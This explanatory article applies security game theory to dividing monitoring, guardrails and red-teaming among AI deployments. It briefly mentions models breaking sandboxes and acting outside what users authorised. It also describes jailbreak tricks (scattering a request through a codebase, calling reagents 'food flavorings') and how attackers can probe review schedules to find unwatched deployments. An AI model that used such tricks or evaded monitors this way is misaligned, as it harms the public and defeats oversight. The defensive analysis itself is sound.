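# How to divide monitoring, guardrails and red-teaming among high-risk AI deployments when attackers concentrate on particular targets

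## What a developer has to protect and what it can spend

Security allocation is the problem of dividing limited protection among several targets when the attacker can study the division and choose where to strike. Airports, coast guards and air marshals have long used game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on other people's choices, to plan their patrols. Companies that build large AI models now face a version of this problem. A developer may offer the same model to the public, to vetted specialists and inside a finished product, but it doesn't have enough computing power or staff to monitor, guard and test each of these to the highest standard. Kim, Choo and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation*, propose applying the patrol models to AI, with auditors and testers in place of guards.

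### Deployments, and what makes one high-risk

A deployment is one model offered to one set of users with one set of tools and permissions, so the same model can be behind several deployments. Anthropic, for example, offers one of its Claude models under two names, Fable and Mythos (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Fable is open to all users and has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology. Mythos has looser safeguards, and organisations have to apply for it through a verification programme. Enterprise customers outside the cybersecurity programme can still use Mythos through Claude Security, a product that scans code for vulnerabilities. Someone who wants this model's hacking skill therefore has three deployments to try, each with different safeguards.

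Whether a deployment is high-risk depends on how severe the worst misuse would be, how many people can reach the model, what tools it has and what those tools are permitted to access. Developers have written most about severity. In its *System Card* (2026) for the 5.1 versions of Fable and Mythos (a system card is the safety document a developer publishes with a model), Anthropic judged that the model had reached CB-1, the level at which it could meaningfully help a person with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic placed it below CB-2, the level at which a model could replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of novel weapons, but acknowledged some uncertainty about this placement.

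The cybersecurity example comes from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes Astra as the company's first model at the "Critical" level of cyber capability. A model reaches that level if it can either find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and turn them into working exploits without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi's commentary on the system card of November 2026, quotes OpenAI's finding that both next-generation models also meet the Critical threshold.

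These levels describe what a model can do, and the same capability is more dangerous in some deployments than in others. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent System Card* (July 2025) lists "broader user reach and terminal access" among the new risks that called for extra safeguards on an agent that could browse the web, run code in a terminal and open a user's files on services such as Google Drive. Stricter safeguards can also offset the risk from wider reach. Fable has far more potential attackers than Mythos but also much stricter blocking. Which of the two is easier to attack depends on whether it is harder to fool a classifier (a program that sorts exchanges into harmful and harmless) or to pass for a vetted customer, and severity levels don't measure either difficulty.

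### Monitors, guardrails and red-team cycles

A monitor is a person or program that examines use of a deployment and flags what looks harmful. A guardrail is a measure that blocks or restricts use. OpenAI and Anthropic draw roughly the same distinction. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) lists blocking safeguards and monitoring as separate layers, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) separates "asynchronous monitoring", which checks use after the fact, from "blocking interventions". A single system can contain both. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a low-compute probe that acts as a monitor by reading the model's internal activity during every exchange and passing suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier, which acts as a guardrail when it stops the answer.

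Monitors use computing power on every exchange, harmful or not. OpenAI runs a monitor for misaligned behaviour (the model acting outside what its users authorised) on all tool-using work that Astra does for outside customers, "with significant compute cost". Anthropic put the extra computing at about 24% for its first generation of classifiers and roughly 1% for the system that followed. Because the computing needed grows with traffic, a popular deployment takes a lot to monitor even if hardly anyone attacks it. Flags only help if someone acts on them, so the developer also has to pay for their review.

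Guardrails may run on the same classifiers, but they also burden legitimate users by blocking harmless requests. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it tuned the safeguards conservatively. The launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (Anthropic, 2026), reported that they triggered in under 5% of sessions and sometimes caught harmless requests. Two months later, the company cut its biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms, but it still blocked work, such as virology and toxicology, that could also help someone make a weapon (Constantin, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026). According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Anthropic counted about 55% fewer blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1 in early testing, and says the safeguards are just as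 robust. If the company's own claim is right, a good part of the earlier blocking added no security.

When a cybersecurity or biology request to Fable is blocked, it goes to an older Claude model, so a researcher who sets off a false alarm gets a weaker answer instead of a refusal. Limiting access is less selective than blocking individual requests. Before Astra's release, OpenAI announced that only a group of testers would get its most advanced cybersecurity functions at first, with wider defensive use to follow. Such a limit doesn't need a classifier to judge each request, but while it lasts it also shuts out defenders who would have used the model to repair their own systems.

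A red-team cycle is one bounded round in which testers attack a deployment so that the developer can find and fix its flaws. Its cost hardly depends on traffic, because a month of testing takes the same staff whether the deployment has a thousand users or a hundred million. But a cycle protects the deployment only after someone fixes the flaws it finds. For example, testers of Anthropic's classifiers found that they could scatter a harmful request through a codebase in innocent-looking pieces and have the model put it back together. They also found that they could have the model refer to dangerous reagents as "food flavorings", which got past a classifier that judged the answer alone. Anthropic then built a new classifier that judges each answer together with its request, which cut successful jailbreaks (attempts to get past a model's safeguards) by more than half when human testers tried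 again.

A red-team cycle commits the developer to further expense, because the fix is usually a better guardrail or monitor with its own running costs. Fixes can also stop working when the model changes, so OpenAI tests its new models against jailbreaks from earlier testing periods. It found that GPT-6.2 had become less resistant to jailbreaks, and then adjusted the boundaries of what the models refuse, a change thezvi describes as a partial remedy.

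### Concentrated attack and careless misuse

Much of the misuse of a public deployment involves little planning. People ask for things they shouldn't have, get a refusal and give up. This careless misuse grows with the number of users and mostly stays on the deployments they already use, whatever the developer does on others. In a concentrated attack, attackers direct their effort at one or a few deployments because those offer the best return. Such an attack may involve very few people and very little traffic, and the attackers adapt to the defences.

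Persistence alone makes a large difference. OpenAI tested Astra, without its production classifiers, against automated attackers that read each answer and adjust their approach, and scored the result harshly: over *n* attempts the defence succeeds only if it holds every time. Suppose that each attempt has a chance *p* of getting through and that attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of them works is then

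$$1-(1-p)^n .$$

If *p* is one in a thousand, an attacker who makes a thousand independent attempts has about a 63% chance of getting at least one bad answer. A thousand careless users who each ask once, with the same odds, would also produce one bad answer on average, but it would go to a random user who may have no use for it, whereas the attacker was looking for it.

Treating attempts as independent probably overstates how well the defence works, because real attackers learn from each refusal. The extreme case is a universal jailbreak, one method that gets past a model's safeguards on most harmful requests of a given kind. Finding one may take weeks, but after that nearly every attempt succeeds.

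### Expected loss

To compare ways of spending, a developer needs a single figure for how badly off each one leaves it. The usual choice is expected loss. For each deployment *i*, take the chance $a_i$ that an attack comes there, the chance $s_i$ that such an attack succeeds, and the loss $L_i$, meaning the harm that the developer counts if it does. Multiply the three and add up over all deployments:

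$$\text{expected loss}=\sum_i a_i \, s_i \, L_i .$$

An "attack" here means a whole campaign, however many attempts it includes. Protection directly changes $s_i$. $L_i$ combines severity and reach, and it is hard to quantify because system cards sort models by capability level but don't estimate the size of the harm. $a_i$ is easy to get wrong. For careless misuse, a developer can estimate it from past traffic and treat it as fixed, but under concentrated attack it depends on all the $s_i$ at once, because the attacker looks for weaknesses before choosing a target.

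In an invented example, a developer runs three deployments, A, B and C, where a successful attack would cause losses of 64, 16 and 4. Only the ratios between these losses matter. The developer has six units to spend on protection, and each unit spent on a deployment halves the chance that an attack there succeeds. An attack on an unprotected deployment always succeeds, so after *x* units the chance is $(1/2)^x$. The table gives $s_i L_i$, the expected loss from an attack on each deployment, for every number of units spent there.

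| Deployment | 0 units | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 64 | 32 | 16 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 16 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| C | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.0625 |

Suppose the developer gives each deployment two units and exactly one attack comes. If the attack is equally likely to target any of the three, the expected loss is (16 + 4 + 1) / 3 = 7. If the attacker instead picks the deployment where the expected harm is greatest, which is A, the expected loss is 16, even though the protection is the same.

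No real deployment follows an exact halving rule, and real success chances are poorly known, but the example is not far-fetched. When Anthropic tested its first generation of classifiers, jailbreaks succeeded 86% of the time without them and 4.4% of the time with them, a little more than four halvings. Those rates apply only to the attacks in the test, though, and the food-flavouring trick became known afterwards. The formula also needs the chance that a whole campaign succeeds, which can be much higher than the success rate per attempt. In more than 198,000 attempts on the newer system, testers found one high-risk vulnerability, a rate close to zero. But an attacker who knows that vulnerability may have a chance of success close to one until the developer repairs it. Kim and colleagues say that two of the main obstacles to using such models on AI are estimating harms and estimating attackers'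 behaviour from scarce records such as jailbreak logs.

### Three terms from game theory

A best response is the choice that serves one side best, given what the other side has chosen. If the developer puts two units on each deployment, the best response for an attacker who wants to do as much harm as possible is to attack A. If the developer then moves all six units to A, the expected harm from an attack there falls to 1, and the attacker's best response becomes B, which is now unprotected and has an expected harm of 16. The developer has protected the deployment where it could lose the most, but it is no better off against this attacker than before. If it knew the attack would come at B, its own best response would be to move its units there, which would leave A exposed again.

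An equilibrium is a pair of plans in which neither side gains by changing its plan alone. The chase between A and B continues because no such pair exists. Game theorists often restore an equilibrium by allowing a mixed strategy, in which a side chooses at random among its options with set probabilities. The order of moves also matters. In the Stackelberg security games that Kim and colleagues want to use, the defender commits to a plan first, and the attacker observes that plan before picking a target. The developer can therefore work out the attacker's best response to each possible plan and commit to the plan for which that response does the least harm. In the example, that plan puts four units on A, two on B and none on C.

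A conflict is zero-sum when the attacker's gain equals the developer's loss. (Kim and colleagues require only that the two sides' payoffs add up to a constant, which doesn't change either side's best choice.) The example has been zero-sum so far, because the developer loses 64 from a successful attack on A and the attacker gains 64. One number per deployment then describes both sides, so a developer that knows its own losses also knows how much the attacker values each target. This may be nearly true of an attacker who wants to cause as much damage as possible, but it isn't true of a thief who only wants free use of a capable model.

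## Spreading protection against an attacker who picks the best target

In the example, the developer did best by putting four units on A, two on B and none on C. This is a minmax allocation, which minimises the attacker's gain from the best available attack. The usual method for finding such a plan comes from research on terrorism. Powell (2007), in *Defending against Terrorist Attacks with Limited Resources*, modelled a defender who divides limited resources among sites and a strategic attacker who picks the best one to attack. In his baseline case the sites are independent, so protecting one does nothing for the others. He also studied defences that cover every site at once, threats that are partly natural, and a defender who is unsure which targets the attacker prefers. The baseline is closest to the example, which has three deployments with separate safeguards and an attacker who gains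 whatever the developer loses.

### Levelling the targets

The *Mathematical Appendix for Is This Paper Dangerous?* (2008) restates Powell's baseline argument. The attacker moves last and strikes the site with the highest expected loss. Knowing this, the defender spends only on that site until its expected loss matches the second-highest. Spending more on the first site alone would then achieve nothing, because the attacker would strike the second. The defender therefore strengthens both, keeping their expected losses equal, and adds another site whenever those losses fall to its level. This continues until the budget runs out.

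In the example, the first two units go to A. They cut the expected loss from an attack there from 64 to 16, equal to the expected loss from an attack on the unprotected B. Each further halving takes two units, one for A and one for B. The next two units bring the expected loss at each deployment down to 8, and the last two bring it down to 4.

A formula gives the same answer. Write $\theta$ for the expected loss at which the procedure stops. A deployment whose loss $L_i$ is above $\theta$ needs $\log_2(L_i/\theta)$ units to come down to it, and any other deployment needs none. The units must add up to the budget:

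$$\sum_i \max\left(0,\ \log_2 \frac{L_i}{\theta}\right)=6 .$$

If only A and B get protection, this becomes $(6-\log_2\theta)+(4-\log_2\theta)=6$, so $\theta=4$. C's loss is no higher than 4, so leaving C out of the sum was correct.

No other division does better. To push the expected loss below 4 everywhere, the developer would need more than four units on A, more than two on B and some on C, but it has only six.

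It makes sense to leave C unprotected even though every attack there succeeds, because a successful attack on C causes a loss of 4, the same as the expected loss from an attack on A or B. If the developer moved half a unit from A to C, the expected loss at C would fall to 2.8, but at A it would rise to 5.7, and the attacker would choose A. Golany, Goldberg and Rothblum (2012), in *Allocating multiple defensive resources in a zero-sum game setting*, find the same structure in a more general model: every protected site ends up at the same level of loss, and sites that start below that level get no protection.

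The number of targets left unprotected depends on how well protection works. Shan and Zhuang (2013), in *Hybrid defensive resource allocations in the face of partially strategic attackers*, applied this kind of model to 47 American urban areas and a budget of $675 million. Against an attacker who always picks the best target, the plan covered six areas when protection was least effective and all 47 when each dollar was a hundred times as effective.

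The case for leaving C out depends on estimating its loss correctly. If a successful attack there actually caused a loss of 8, the attacker would choose C and the developer would lose 8. With the correct figure, the developer could have held the loss to about 5 everywhere by giving C two-thirds of a unit. C also has careless users, whom the model ignores, so a developer would be unlikely to switch off every safeguard there. The advice to leave C out applies to the six units meant for stopping a determined attacker.

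A developer rarely has its whole budget at the start, so it matters whether early spending will still be in the right place later. Golany, Goldberg and Rothblum show that it will be when there is a single kind of protection, because the best amount for each site stays the same or rises as the budget grows. In the example, three more units would go to A, B and C, one each, and halve the loss to 2.

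With several kinds of protection, this can fail. In their counterexample, two sites have losses of 2 and 1, and the defender has one unit of a resource that removes 1 at the larger site or 0.6 at the smaller. The defender puts it on the larger site, which leaves both at 1. Later the defender gets two units of another resource, each of which removes 0.8 at the larger site but only 0.2 at the smaller. The best plan then is to move the original unit to the smaller site and put both new ones on the larger, which brings both sites down to 0.4. If the original unit stays where it was, the larger remaining loss can't fall below 0.68. Monitors, guardrails and red-team cycles are also different kinds of resource. A review team that a developer hired for its riskiest deployment may be more useful elsewhere once that deployment has a good classifier.

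### Equal and proportional splits

Simpler rules, such as an equal split across deployments, are easier to justify in a budget meeting. Public bodies use equal splits, at least in part. *Target-Based Model of Efficient Allocation of Federal Resources to the States* (Cromwell and Drozd, 2008) describes a fund that Congress set up after the attacks of September 11, 2001, with more than a third of the money split equally among all states. In the example, an equal split leads to a loss of 16, four times the loss under the minmax allocation with the same budget.

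Dividing protection in proportion to loss gives A too much and B too little. A accounts for 64 of the total loss of 84, so it gets about 4.6 units, while B gets 1.1 and C gets 0.3. The expected loss falls to 2.7 at A but only to 7.2 at B, so the attacker chooses B. Proportional division fails because each unit halves the loss instead of removing a fixed amount. A's loss is four times B's, and two extra halvings make them equal, so A needs two more units than B rather than four times as many.

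Actual budgets have erred in the other direction. In the data Shan and Zhuang use, New York accounted for about 52% of the expected property losses across 47 urban areas but received about 7% of the federal urban security grants in 2004. One of their illustrative plans, for an attacker who is 80% likely to be strategic, gives New York about 44%. That figure depends on a made-up value for how effective protection is, but a modest change to the value wouldn't close the gap.

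### Planning from past attacks

A developer with good logs may prefer to put protection where past attacks occurred. Suppose that 10% of past attacks were on A, 30% on B and 60% on C. Weighting each loss by these frequencies gives 6.4, 4.8 and 2.4. Each unit of protection halves the remaining weighted loss on its deployment, so the average loss is lowest when the three weighted losses are equal. This takes about 2.6 units on A, 2.2 on B and 1.2 on C.

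| Plan | Units on A, B and C | Expected loss if the attacker picks the best target | Expected loss if the past pattern holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 2, 2, 2 | 16 | 3.4 |
| In proportion to loss | 4.6, 1.1, 0.3 | 7.2 | 4.4 |
| From past frequency | 2.6, 2.2, 1.2 | 10.5 | 3.1 |
| Minmax | 4, 2, 0 | 4 | 4 |

If the pattern holds, the plan built on past attacks has an expected loss of 3.1, against 4 for the minmax allocation. If a strategic attacker turns to A, its expected loss is 10.5, while the minmax allocation still gives 4. So the developer is choosing between saving 0.9 when the future looks like the past and saving 6.5 when it doesn't. (The proportional split does worse than the minmax allocation in both cases.)

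Golany, Kaplan and colleagues (2009), in *Nature plays with dice*, compare these two kinds of threat in general. They find that a defender facing probabilistic risk, where chance decides what gets hit, should focus on the priority sites where its resources have the most effect. A defender facing strategic risk, where an adversary chooses the target, should spread its resources to reduce the potential damage at the most vulnerable sites. Neither policy matches the proportional rule, which they describe as common practice.

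This looks like the reverse of the example, where the plan for chance covers all three deployments and the plan for an adversary covers only two. The results differ because the models assume different returns. Golany and colleagues assume that each unit removes the same amount of harm, so a defender against chance keeps spending on the site where a unit does the most good until that site is safe. Under the halving rule, each unit on a deployment does half as much as the one before, so even a defender against chance soon does better by spending elsewhere. "Spread out against strategic attackers" is therefore poor advice without knowing the returns. In both models, the defender tries to lower the average harm across sites against chance and the maximum harm at any site against an adversary.

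Past frequencies also reflect past defences, so attackers who went to C because it was the easiest to break into may leave once it isn't. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, criticise using the expected-loss formula with attack chances fixed in advance. They imagine an attacker who knows how the defender ranks five possible attacks and always chooses the middle one, since the defender may be ready for the top two and the bottom two may be too hard. Any ranking then leads the attacker to choose an attack other than the one ranked first, however expert the people who made the ranking.

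Keeping the estimates secret doesn't fully solve this, because the attacker can do its own research. In Brown and Cox's worked example, an attacker can try one of two plots, with success chances of 60% and 30%. A defender who relies on these figures expects the attacker to choose the more promising plot and defends only against that one, which cuts its toll from a million deaths to 100,000. But if the attacker can find out beforehand whether that plot would work, 40% of the time it will learn that the plot would fail and switch to the other. Against such an attacker, the single strong defence saves 540,000 lives on average, whereas a weaker defence against both plots, which limits the toll of either to 200,000, saves 576,000.

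The margin is small and depends on the numbers chosen. If the attacker can learn very little in advance, it is right to defend against the more promising plot alone. Attackers on AI models are probably closer to being well informed, because they can test a jailbreak many times before using it for anything serious.

When a defender can't tell what an attacker will find out, Brown and Cox recommend listing all the attack probabilities the defender can't rule out and minimising the highest expected loss they could produce. If the defender can't rule out any, this is the minmax allocation.

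### When the attacker can't see the defences

Powell's attacker sees the defender's whole allocation before choosing a target. This is a fair approximation for a public deployment, since anyone with an account can send test requests and see which ones get through. A deployment that only vetted organisations can use is harder to inspect. Iqbal, Chappell and Abbott (2025) use the same order of moves in *Analytical Stackelberg Resource Allocation in Sequential Attacker–Defender Games*. They warn that noisy observation or a defender who only partly commits can erase the difference between the attacker moving second and both sides moving at the same time.

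In a zero-sum conflict, this matters little. In the 2012 model of Golany and colleagues, the two sides choose simultaneously, and the defender's equilibrium plan still minimises the worst loss. In the example, suppose that an attacker who knows nothing about the safeguards tosses a coin to pick A or B. Even a developer that knew about the coin could do no better than to put four units on A and two on B, for an average loss of 4. The attacker can't gain by choosing differently, because the expected loss is 4 whichever target it picks. These two plans form the equilibrium that was missing when the developer moved all its units back and forth between A and B.

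Only the attacker randomises here. *Sequential, nonzero-sum "Blotto"* (Powell, 2009) proves that in a related model, a defender who moves first always has one fixed best plan. Random plans do help, however, when protection can't be divided finely, as with a patrol.

Assuming a well-informed attacker is also the cautious choice. Brown, Carlyle and colleagues (2006), in *Defending Critical Infrastructure*, advise planners to assume that terrorists have all the information they need and will use their limited resources to do as much damage as possible. In the example, the developer's loss under the minmax allocation is 4 whether the attacker is fully informed or guessing, so by being cautious it gives up only the chance to exploit a less informed attacker's ignorance.

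### When there is more than one attack

The baseline attacker strikes once, but repeated attacks needn't change the plan as long as they are separate. In Shan and Zhuang's model, the loss grows in proportion to the total amount of attacking, but the best allocation doesn't depend on it. If each deployment in the example were attacked once, the minmax allocation would lose 12 on average, and no other division of six units would lose less.

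The plan works even less well if a single discovery opens several deployments at once, as a universal jailbreak can, because the deployments are then no longer independent. Stronger protection can also change how hard attackers try. In *Balancing Terrorism and Natural Disasters*, Zhuang and Bier (2007) let the attacker choose how much effort to spend, and found that some attackers work harder to make up for their lower chance of success, while others cut back because the attack has become less profitable.

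The halving rule assumes that the attacker's effort is fixed. If an attacker who used to give up after a day now keeps going for a week, a unit of protection may cut their chance of success by much less than half. A developer that tests its safeguards only with testers who have a fixed time limit would miss this.

### When the attacker chooses badly

Real attackers may follow habit, copy each other or misjudge their chances. Shan and Zhuang asked how often this has to happen before a defender should stop planning for a strategic attacker, by which they mean one who sees the defences and picks the target with the highest expected loss. In their hybrid model the attacker is strategic with probability *q*, and otherwise strikes each target *i* with a fixed probability $f_i$. With the symbols of the running example, and one attack, the defender minimises

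$$q\,\max_i\,(s_i L_i)\;+\;(1-q)\sum_i f_i\, s_i L_i .$$

Setting *q* to 1 gives the minmax allocation, and setting it to 0 gives the plan based on past frequency. Shan and Zhuang then compared two mistaken defenders, one who assumes the attacker is always strategic and one who assumes it never is. For each case they calculated a threshold for the probability that the attacker is non-strategic. Below that threshold, the defender who always assumes a strategic attacker loses less.

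In their main cases, with non-strategic attacks spread evenly over the top one, two, five or all 47 urban areas, the threshold was never lower than 73%. It stayed above 58% across budgets from zero to $2 billion, though they acknowledge that it can fall below 50% in extreme cases. They recommend planning for a strategic attacker by default, especially when a government has no idea which kind it faces. A government that wrongly assumes a strategic attacker usually loses only a little more than it had to, while one that wrongly relies on fixed frequencies can lose a lot more.

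When the non-strategic attacker was equally likely to hit any of the 47 areas, the two defenders chose the same plan. This follows from the exponential form of protection that Shan and Zhuang use, which includes the halving rule as a special case. Likewise, if past attacks in the example had fallen equally on A, B and C, the developer would put four units on A, two on B and none on C. The plan based on past frequency does badly in the example because the actual attacks were concentrated on C, where they did the least harm.

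With the example's past pattern, the threshold is about 88%. The minmax allocation always loses 4, while the plan based on past frequency loses 3.1 if attacks follow the past pattern and 10.5 if the attacker is strategic. The two plans break even when the chance of a strategic attacker is about 12%. A developer that trusted its estimate of *q* could plan for the mixture directly, but it would gain little. At a 20% chance of a strategic attacker, the best plan puts about 3.7 units on A, 1.7 on B and 0.6 on C, for an expected loss of 3.8, compared with 4 for the minmax allocation and 4.6 for the plan based on past frequency. Once that chance reaches about 44%, the best plan is the minmax allocation.

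If anything, these comparisons favor planning from past attacks, because they assume that the defender knows the fixed probabilities exactly. A developer estimating those probabilities from its own logs will get them partly wrong, which makes that plan worse but does not affect the minmax allocation.

The relevant share is the share of strategic attackers among those who could cause the full loss. The losses of 64, 16 and 4 are for successful attacks that do serious harm, and most careless requests couldn't lead to one. But careless users probably set off far more flags than determined attackers do, so the strategic share of flagged requests might be well under 12%, while the relevant share is likely to be much higher.

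### When the first units buy nothing

Under diminishing returns, each extra unit of protection on a target does less than the one before, as in the halving rule. Zhuang and Bier call this assumption crucial to their analysis, and point out that it can fail if a defence needs some minimum investment before it becomes very effective. AI safeguards often need such an investment. A classifier, for example, blocks nothing until someone has gathered its training data, trained it and connected it to the deployment.

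Suppose that the first two units spent on any deployment go entirely to this preparation, and that each later unit halves the chance of success as before. Four units then reduce the expected loss at A to 16, the same as at B. The next two prepare a defence for B but don't reduce the loss. After spending all six units, the developer still loses 16, compared with 4 if no preparation were needed. A manager who judged the fifth and sixth units by their immediate effect would have cancelled them. Spending them on A wouldn't have helped either, because the expected loss at B would still be 16.

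Levelling the expected loss across deployments is still the right goal here, because the attacker still goes wherever it is highest. To do this, the developer has to work out how many units each deployment needs, including those used for preparation, to bring its expected loss down to a given level. It then has to find the lowest level for which the total fits its budget. Putting each unit where it shows the quickest improvement won't achieve this.

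## Fixed, random and secret allocations

The minmax allocation is a fixed plan, and an attacker gains nothing by knowing it, because the developer can split its units as finely as it likes. It can't split a small team of human reviewers that way. If investigating a suspicious campaign takes the whole team, the developer has to pick one deployment at a time, and an attacker who knows its choice will target a different one.

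### One review team and two deployments

Suppose the developer has one review team and no other protection. The team can cover A (loss 64) or B (loss 16), and any attack on the covered deployment fails. If the team always covers A, the attacker picks B and the developer loses 16, compared with 64 if the team always covers B.

The developer does better by choosing at random each day. If the team covers A with probability *p*, an attack on A has an expected loss of 64(1 − *p*) and an attack on B has an expected loss of 16*p*. The attacker takes whichever is larger, so the developer makes them equal:

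$$64(1-p)=16p,\qquad p=0.8 .$$

If the team covers A 80% of the time and B 20% of the time, the expected loss is 12.8 whether the attacker chooses A or B. C, with a loss of 4, is still not worth attacking. The developer has cut its expected loss by a fifth without hiring anyone. This is the same levelling as before, but with probabilities of coverage instead of units.

The example is a small Stackelberg security game. In the general form, the defender has two payoffs for each target *i*: $U_i^c$ if an attack comes while the target is covered, and $U_i^u$ if it comes while the target is uncovered. The attacker has two payoffs of its own. The defender commits to a probability of coverage $c_i$ for each target, so an attack on *i* gives the defender, on average,

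$$c_i\,U_i^c+(1-c_i)\,U_i^u .$$

The attacker observes the coverage probabilities and picks the target where its expected payoff is highest. At target A, the defender's payoff is 0 if the target is covered and −64 if it isn't. The payoffs can take any values, as long as coverage helps the defender and hurts the attacker.

Randomising helps only if the team stops a large enough share of the attacks on the deployment it covers. In this example, that share must be more than three-quarters before any time spent on B is worthwhile. If the team stops only half, keeping it on A all the time still leaves an expected loss of 32 there, against 16 at B. The attacker therefore still picks A, and the team has no reason to spend time on B.

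### What to randomise

Randomising protection is wasteful when the developer could have divided it instead. Four units on A reduce the expected loss there to 4. If the developer tossed a coin between three units and five, the expected loss would be 8 or 2, an average of 5. The average is higher because, under the halving rule, removing the fourth unit adds 4 to the expected loss, while adding a fifth subtracts only 2.

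Afiouni, Černý and colleagues (2025), in *Colonel Blotto with Battlefield Games*, find a similar difference in a family of zero-sum games where players assign soldiers to battlefields. Players randomise over assignments when soldiers are indivisible, but a fixed assignment can be an equilibrium when soldiers are divisible, for instance if only the defender has soldiers and the payoffs change in proportion to their number.

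| Resource | Can the developer divide it? | Does randomising help? |
|---|---|---|
| Human review | Only down to a reviewer or a case | Yes, while attackers can't see where the reviewers are |
| Audits of vetted customers | One customer at a time | Yes, because customers can't prepare for an unknown date |
| Red-team cycles | Usually one deployment per cycle | Until attackers notice the repairs |
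| Always-on classifier | Yes, by size and blocking threshold | No |
| Access limits | Yes, by customer or function | No, because honest customers need stable rules |

Another reason to keep a classifier on is that blocks are immediate and attackers can easily retry. If a classifier checked a random half of all requests, an attacker who sent the same request ten times would have a 99.9% chance of getting it through unchecked at least once.

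The more exchanges an attack takes, the more likely random human review is to catch it. If reviewers read one exchange in twenty and close any account they catch, an attacker who needs fifty harmful exchanges has about a 92% chance of getting caught. But review usually comes after the model has answered, so it does little against a request where one answer does all the harm. The assumption that a covered attack fails is therefore reasonable only for long campaigns.

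A developer can keep its red-team rotation only partly secret. If it tests deployments in random order, an attacker who spends weeks on a jailbreak for B can't tell whether the testers are about to find the same flaw. Once the developer has repaired B, though, anyone can discover by probing that B has become harder to break.

### What attackers can learn by probing

An attacker who finds out that the team covers A 80% of the time gains nothing, because the expected loss is 12.8 at both deployments. But an attacker who always knew where the team was that day would strike the uncovered deployment, causing a loss of 16 on 80% of days and 64 on the other 20%, or 25.6 on average. That is twice the loss when the team's daily location is secret, and also more than the loss of 16 from keeping the team at A permanently.

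If the day's assignment leaks with probability *ℓ*, the 80/20 plan loses 12.8(1 + *ℓ*), which reaches 16 when *ℓ* is one-quarter. The 80/20 split is best until *ℓ* reaches that point, after which the team should stay on A permanently. No split in between does better, so a developer that can't keep its review schedule reasonably secret shouldn't randomise.

The developer therefore has to protect the schedule, but can be less careful with the policy behind it, which an attacker could estimate anyway. The attacker could open a throwaway account on B on each of ten different days, misuse each one and count how many the reviewers close. This would estimate the 20% coverage with a standard error of about 13 percentage points, or 4 points with a hundred accounts.

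The same trick can expose the schedule if reviewers act quickly. An attacker can send bait to both deployments in the morning, then in the afternoon attack whichever one hasn't closed the account. Waiting a few days before closing accounts would hide which deployment the team is reviewing, but it would also let real attackers keep using their accounts in the meantime.

A developer could also keep a fixed plan secret. That may work well while attackers are guessing, but a single leak helps them until the developer changes the plan. If the developer instead draws a new plan at random every day, a leaked plan is no use the next day. Bier has also found that public defences can be better than secret ones.

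### Blotto games

Unlike in a Stackelberg game, where the attacker can see the defender's plan, neither side in a Blotto game sees the other's. Two players simultaneously divide fixed budgets among several contests, and whoever puts more into a contest wins its whole value. The mathematician Émile Borel wrote down the first version in 1921, according to *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma* (Paarporn and Marden, 2026), a survey of these games for engineers.

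Players in a Blotto game usually have to randomize their allocations. Suppose that a developer has six units, an attacker has five, and three deployments are equally valuable. Under any fixed plan, the developer's two weakest deployments have at most four units between them, so an attacker who guesses the plan can put more units on both and leave the developer with only one deployment. If both sides randomize optimally, the weaker side's average share of the total value is half the ratio of the smaller budget to the larger, according to Paarporn and Marden's formula for this case. The attacker's share is therefore 5/12, and the developer keeps 1.75 deployments on average.

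The survey also covers a harsher game, in which the attacker wins by breaking any one target and the defender wins only by holding them all. Each side has to keep to its budget only on average, which makes the game solvable. The attacker's best strategy is to put everything on one target chosen at random, and the defender's is to draw a random amount and put that same amount on every target. With three targets, the defender does as badly as if the attacker's budget were tripled. If the budgets are equal, the defender holds all three targets only one time in six, and it needs three times the attacker's budget to have an even chance of holding them all.

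A Blotto game only roughly describes most attacks on AI deployments. The larger effort doesn't always win, because an outsider with one good idea can beat a large testing team. Developers' blocking classifiers are also easy to probe, so attackers usually know something about the defenses when they choose a target. The game more closely matches the search for new jailbreaks, where the developer's testers and attackers both look for flaws in some of the deployments and neither side knows where the other is looking until somebody finds one.

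### When the developer can't tell who is watching

A developer often won't know whether an attacker has studied its defences. In *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games*, Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues (2011) asked whether a defender in this position should use the plan that works best against an attacker who observes the coverage probabilities, or an equilibrium plan for the game in which neither side sees the other's choice before making its own.

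For a large class of games, they prove that the defender doesn't have to choose. When the attacker strikes one target, the defender's equilibrium plans in the unseen game are exactly the plans that minimise the attacker's best payoff, even if the game isn't zero-sum. The value of extra coverage at a target is the amount it saves the defender if that target is attacked, multiplied by the chance of an attack there. If the defender's savings differ from the attacker's losses, a different mix of attack probabilities makes the same plan a best response. Any of the defender's equilibrium plans forms an equilibrium with any of the attacker's, so the defender can't pick the wrong one.

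The best plan against a watching attacker also belongs to this set if every resource that can cover a group of targets can also cover any part of that group. A dog team that covers one airport terminal at a time meets this condition, as does the review team in the example. Air marshals don't, because they have to fly whole tours and can't protect the outbound flight without the return.

The condition matters because a defender whose plan the attacker can see may want to leave a target slightly exposed, to draw the attack to where it does less harm. If the defender can cover two targets only as a pair, it may have to reduce coverage of both to expose one. If the attacker can't see the plan, the defender can't use it to steer the attack and has no reason to hold back coverage.

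Such cases seem to be rare. Korzhyk and colleagues generated 1,000 random ten-target games for each of many settings. When the attacker struck only once and resources had to cover targets in groups, there were under 6% of games in which the best watched plan was not an equilibrium plan, and these exceptions disappeared as the number of possible groups grew. They were much more common when the attacker could strike two or three targets at once.

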